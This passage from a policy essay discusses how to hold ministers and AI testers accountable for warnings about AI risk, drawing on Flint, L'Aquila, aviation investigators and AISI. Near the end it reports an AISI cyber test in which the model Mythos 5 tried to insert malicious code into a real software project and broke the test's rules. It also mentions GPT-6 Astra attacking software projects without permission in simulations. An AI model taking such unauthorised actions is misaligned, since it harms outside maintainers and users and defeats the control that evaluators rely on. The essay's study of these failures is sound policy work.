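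Ministers count as public authorities under the bill, but in a February debate peers asked why members of both Houses were exempt from the offence of misleading the public (Westminster Brief's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*). The duty of candour also covers some private companies, such as those with health and safety responsibilities for an incident or a direct contract to provide the public service involved. It would probably cover a water company, but probably not an AI developer that had only sold the attackers a subscription, even though the developer would hold much of the evidence.

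### The Flint water prosecutions

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, then run by a state-appointed manager, began taking its water from the Flint River to save money. Officials didn't have the water treated to stop it corroding old pipes, and lead got into the tap water. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that spreads through water systems, killed at least 12 people. Residents complained within weeks of the switch, and in 2015 an expert at the US Environmental Protection Agency warned about the lead in a memo.

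Michigan's attorney general charged 15 people from 2016. Seven, mostly engineers and managers below the top of their departments, pleaded no contest to minor offences and avoided jail. In 2019 new prosecutors dropped the remaining cases and started again. In January 2021 they announced charges against nine people, including the former state health director, whom they accused of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about Legionnaires' disease. They charged the former governor, Rick Snyder, with two counts of wilful neglect of duty, each carrying up to a year in jail.

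No jury heard any of these nine cases. The prosecutors had used an unusual procedure in which a single judge examined the evidence in secret and issued the charges. In June 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a judge had no power to do that. Lower courts threw out the charges, and the prosecutors gave up in October 2023 after losing their last appeal.

The Flint cases leave open whether a jury would convict a governor for ignoring warnings. They show that senior defendants with good lawyers and years to fight can use a procedural mistake to badly damage a prosecution, while more junior defendants have reason to take a deal early. Residents received a civil settlement of about $626 million, nearly all of it paid by the state, and so by taxpayers.

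### The L'Aquila trial

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had frightened residents for months. Six days before the earthquake, the national civil protection agency brought experts there to assess the danger. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, wrongly told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. He also agreed when the interviewer suggested a glass of wine.

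In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about reassurances given to residents before the earthquake. Families testified that relatives who would normally have slept outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside because of what they heard. Many scientists abroad mistakenly thought the seven were going to prison for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

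An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later. De Bernardinis's conviction stood, with a suspended two-year sentence. Before the experts' meeting, police had recorded his boss, Guido Bertolaso, describing it as a media operation to calm the public. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

Only the conviction of the man who had spoken on camera was upheld. Bertolaso had arranged the meeting and wanted it to calm people, but it was easier to prove that one broadcast had directly led one family to stay indoors. By that logic, a minister who told water companies in April that there was nothing to worry about would run a greater legal risk than one who didn't tell them anything.

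### Deterrence and defensive conduct

Supporters of prosecution hope that the threat of prison will make officials take warnings seriously. JUSTICE calls the Hillsborough offences "a meaningful deterrent". But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in 2013 and found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence.

A minister who ignores a warning is very unlikely to be convicted. If there is a 2% chance of an attack within the year, a 50% chance that the letter then comes out, and a 10% chance that a prosecutor wins the case, the minister's risk of conviction is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If officials had to send every unanswered warning to a committee chair, the minister would almost certainly face a much milder consequence in April.

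Fear of prosecution also changes behaviour in ways that don't make anyone safer. When David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in frequently sued specialities in 2003, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans or avoiding risky patients. The true share may be lower, because doctors have reasons to complain about lawsuits. In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, Italian authorities warned people in part of Tuscany to leave their homes overnight in case of an earthquake, which didn't come. The trial may have made them more cautious, though one false alarm is weak evidence.

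A law that makes imprisonment depend on having been aware of a risk gives officials a reason to keep warnings out of the minister's papers and to give advice by phone. It could therefore leave less evidence than having no such law.

Criminal penalties are best kept for conduct that careful officials can easily avoid, such as destroying a warning, hiding it from an inquiry or lying about it. Officials can follow that rule without correctly predicting an attack. Publicity and the possible loss of the job are enough for a bad decision made openly. An official who can point to a dated, reasoned decision should have a complete defence, even if the harm follows.

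The table shows how each device would apply to the minister in the water-system case, assuming the Hillsborough Law is in force in the form the Commons passed.

| Device | Earliest effect | What the minister would face |
|---|---|---|
| Committee questions | Whenever MPs learn of the letter | A public hearing; no formal penalty for a poor answer |
| Signed direction not to act | 1 April | Officials alert water companies unless the minister signs; the committee chairs see the letters |
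| Public inquiry | About three and a half years after the attack | Criticism in a report |
| Hillsborough Law | After the attack | Probably nothing for ignoring the letter; up to two years in prison for hiding it or lying about it |

Only the direction reliably has an effect before September, and it works even if the minister never opens the letter. It would still fail if AISI's staff, knowing that each formal warning would start this process, called their finding something else.

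## How answerability changes what evaluators report

If each formal warning forced a minister to act or sign a refusal, the minister would have a reason to press AISI to soften, delay or drop it. If the law also punished testers who stayed silent before a disaster, they would have a reason to warn about everything. Some people conclude that attaching consequences to warnings makes them less reliable, and that ministers would learn more from findings that don't require anyone to act.

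Something like the first problem happened to crime figures in England and Wales. Police forces had targets for cutting crime, and their own officers recorded the crimes. In 2014 the police inspectorate found that forces failed to record about 19% of the crimes people reported to them, and a Commons committee put much of the blame on targets. A separate national survey, which asks households about crimes they have suffered, was far less exposed to this problem because its interviewers had no targets to meet. This supports separating the people who measure from the people who stand to lose more than it supports removing consequences. AISI is part of a government department, so its position is closer to that of the police than to that of the survey.

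Banks provide an example of over-warning. American regulators fine banks that fail to report suspected money laundering but seldom penalise a needless report. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that such fines make banks report so much that investigators struggle to find the cases that matter. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. Some of those came from growth in payments and better detection software, so the total alone doesn't prove Takáts right.

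The hypothetical test described earlier clears 884 of 1,000 models, and two of those 884 are dangerous. If testers could lose their jobs over those two, but never over a false alarm, they would be safest warning about all 1,000. The minister would then know only that about one model in 50 is dangerous, which was known before testing. At £100,000 per reply, answering the warnings would cost £100 million instead of £11.6 million. So whoever reviews the testers' work should ask about false alarms as well as missed dangers.

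### The White House and the American centre

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's findings don't bind anybody. The centre has still faced political interference, which suggests that findings don't need binding consequences to attract it.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*,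 which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information). A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials revealed the informal reporting to a White House office to the Associated Press, speaking anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre.

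Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cyber attacks and biological weapons, or have findings altered or muted to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded.

The supporters have a point about influence. Before the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, the centre seems to have tested at least one of them, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which came out of a struggle among people the president listened to. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which probably helps its findings get attention. Their argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's budget. Cairncross, who would be one of the officials' new bosses, helped to order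 the halt in publication.

The security reason for the halt is plausible, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. Officials were worried that advanced models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and attackers might use a detailed assessment to choose a model. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the administration's security aims, asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's published work on flaws in DeepSeek's Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid them.

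The halt was also only partial. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with the American centre that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models. American companies would have welcomed that result, but a single post on a British website is too little evidence to show that officials allowed only flattering findings to be published.

Nobody outside the government knows how much these events were driven by security, politics or a contest between departments. Burns's successor resigned after a few months for reasons that aren't public, and no evidence has emerged that anyone changed a particular finding. But the year's events show that officials will take control of a testing body even when its findings have no legal force, so leaving warnings without consequences wouldn't protect them from interference.

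### Why air accident investigators don't assign blame

Aviation has dealt with this problem by giving investigation and punishment to different people, since a mechanic who expects an investigator to punish them has good reason to say nothing. Under the international rules on air accidents, investigators look for causes to prevent the next accident, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The NTSB can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect.

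The board was less independent when Congress created it in 1967, with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the head of the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

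The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation because the board's work might require it to criticise other agencies. The same act required the transportation secretary to reply within 90 days to each recommendation the board sent the department. Investigators have worked under this rule for half a century and have continued to make unwelcome recommendations. This is the best evidence that a duty to reply needn't distort warnings, though outsiders can't count the recommendations that the board toned down before sending.

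Legal independence doesn't fully protect officials. Presidents may remove members of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

American aviation also has a system for getting warnings from people who fear punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such errors to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

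### Separating AI testers from ministers and developers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is already separate from enforcement, and it wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". But it still depends on ministers and developers.

Accident investigators need companies' help too, since manufacturers know their own aircraft best. The NTSB lets companies contribute engineers (but not lawyers) to an investigation, and can remove a company that breaks the rules. It removed Tesla in April 2018, after Tesla published its own claims about a fatal crash in California. The NTSB could finish the investigation without the company because it had the wreck and could demand documents. If AISI had a dispute with a developer over an unreleased model, the developer would still control access to the model.

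Copying the aviation arrangement would therefore require a legal right of access. Parliament could then let a separate regulator enforce the rules, as the Commons committee proposes, and adopt the FAA's approach to disclosure. A developer that promptly told AISI about a dangerous flaw would escape a penalty for having the flaw, but not for hiding it or leaving it unfixed. This protection should cover what developers disclose but not the warning itself, because a rule meant to encourage frankness would mostly protect the minister if it made the March letter inadmissible in court.

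Dependence on developers hasn't obviously silenced AISI. In September it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software projects without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed several weaknesses AISI found in their models. These are good signs, though readers can't tell from published criticism what testers decided to leave out.

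In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a partial answer, which is to use federally funded research centres as assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they take no money from developers. But several work for the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to take on more work, including helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and shaping the requirements they must meet. AISI has the expertise for this, but it would then have a stake in the success of firms whose work it might have to criticise. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of that conflict. If AISI takes on the work, a separate team should probably do it.

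AISI doesn't need full independence to be protected from ministers. If it had to file each draft estimate with the National Audit Office, the auditors could ask why 2% in a draft had become 0.7% in the letter, just below the trigger. A law could also require ministers to give Parliament written reasons for dismissing AISI's director.

### Judging the process or the outcome

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability and concluded that expecting to justify a decision often doesn't improve it. People think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. It also matters that they don't know the audience's views, and that the audience cares more about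 accuracy and how they reached the decision than about a particular result.

People tend to shift towards their audience's view when they know it, and to look for reasons why they were right once they have committed themselves. Both tendencies are a problem for a tester whose boss has publicly promised a fast release, and for a minister whom MPs first question in October.

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had people invest in a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less new money into it than those who expected to be judged on the results. Fear of a bad result seems to make people defend what they have already done. A minister who dismissed a first warning might likewise defend that choice when a second one arrived.

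Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) later found limits to this advantage. In their experiments, judging people on their process helped in simple prediction tasks, where each piece of information counted separately, but not in complicated ones, where the pieces interacted.

Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, ran a much larger test in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, the accuracy of their forecasts, both, or neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than those who answered for neither. People who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to others, and those who answered for both gained some of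 each benefit.

The forecasters could improve because they answered many questions and soon learned the outcomes, which a minister who gets one warning can't do. A year without an attack is very likely whether the annual risk is 2% or 0.5%, so it is almost no evidence for one estimate over the other. Ministers should therefore answer for how they handled a warning, and so should testers when the danger is rare. Testers also make predictions that they can check within weeks, such as whether a developer's fix will hold, and a reviewer could score those for accuracy.

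### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

AISI has also had to account for its own conduct, after Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during the July hacking test. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI notified OpenAI, whose model was also involved, on 3 August. It published its report the next day, having already notified GitHub, which hosts the project.

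The report was frank about AISI's mistakes. AISI staff had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the test live. In some runs, a badly written task led the model to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but the model also broke the rules in runs where it could have succeeded without doing so.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a later inquiry, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The same day, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined the model's part in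 the incident. OpenAI promised to review how it grants outside testers internet access and weaker safeguards.

Opinions differ on how to divide the blame. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier blames the companies more than independent evaluators, but thinks everyone who tests these models must understand how "relentlessly proactive" they are.

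AISI disclosed all this within a week, though no AI law required it to. This supports the view that people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment. But GitHub, two developers and a suspicious maintainer were bound to know something about the incident, so AISI could hardly have kept it quiet. It is less clear how AISI would treat a mistake that only its own staff knew about.

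AISI also had a large say in who would judge it. It investigated itself, and in August it was still discussing the scope of an outside review with METR. METR has the right expertise, but an organisation shouldn't negotiate the terms of its own review, just as a minister shouldn't write the terms of an inquiry into their own conduct. The National Audit Office could instead appoint technical reviewers automatically whenever a test affects outsiders. These reviewers could also check a sample of the models that AISI had cleared, since otherwise nobody re-examines those until something goes wrong.

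In the water-system case, the reviewers would ask AISI how it arrived at 2%, whether anyone had pressed for a lower figure, and why it never followed up. If the staff had assumed that someone in the department was dealing with the letter, dismissing them would teach their successors to admit less. Requiring staff to follow up on any unanswered warning after 30 days would do more good.
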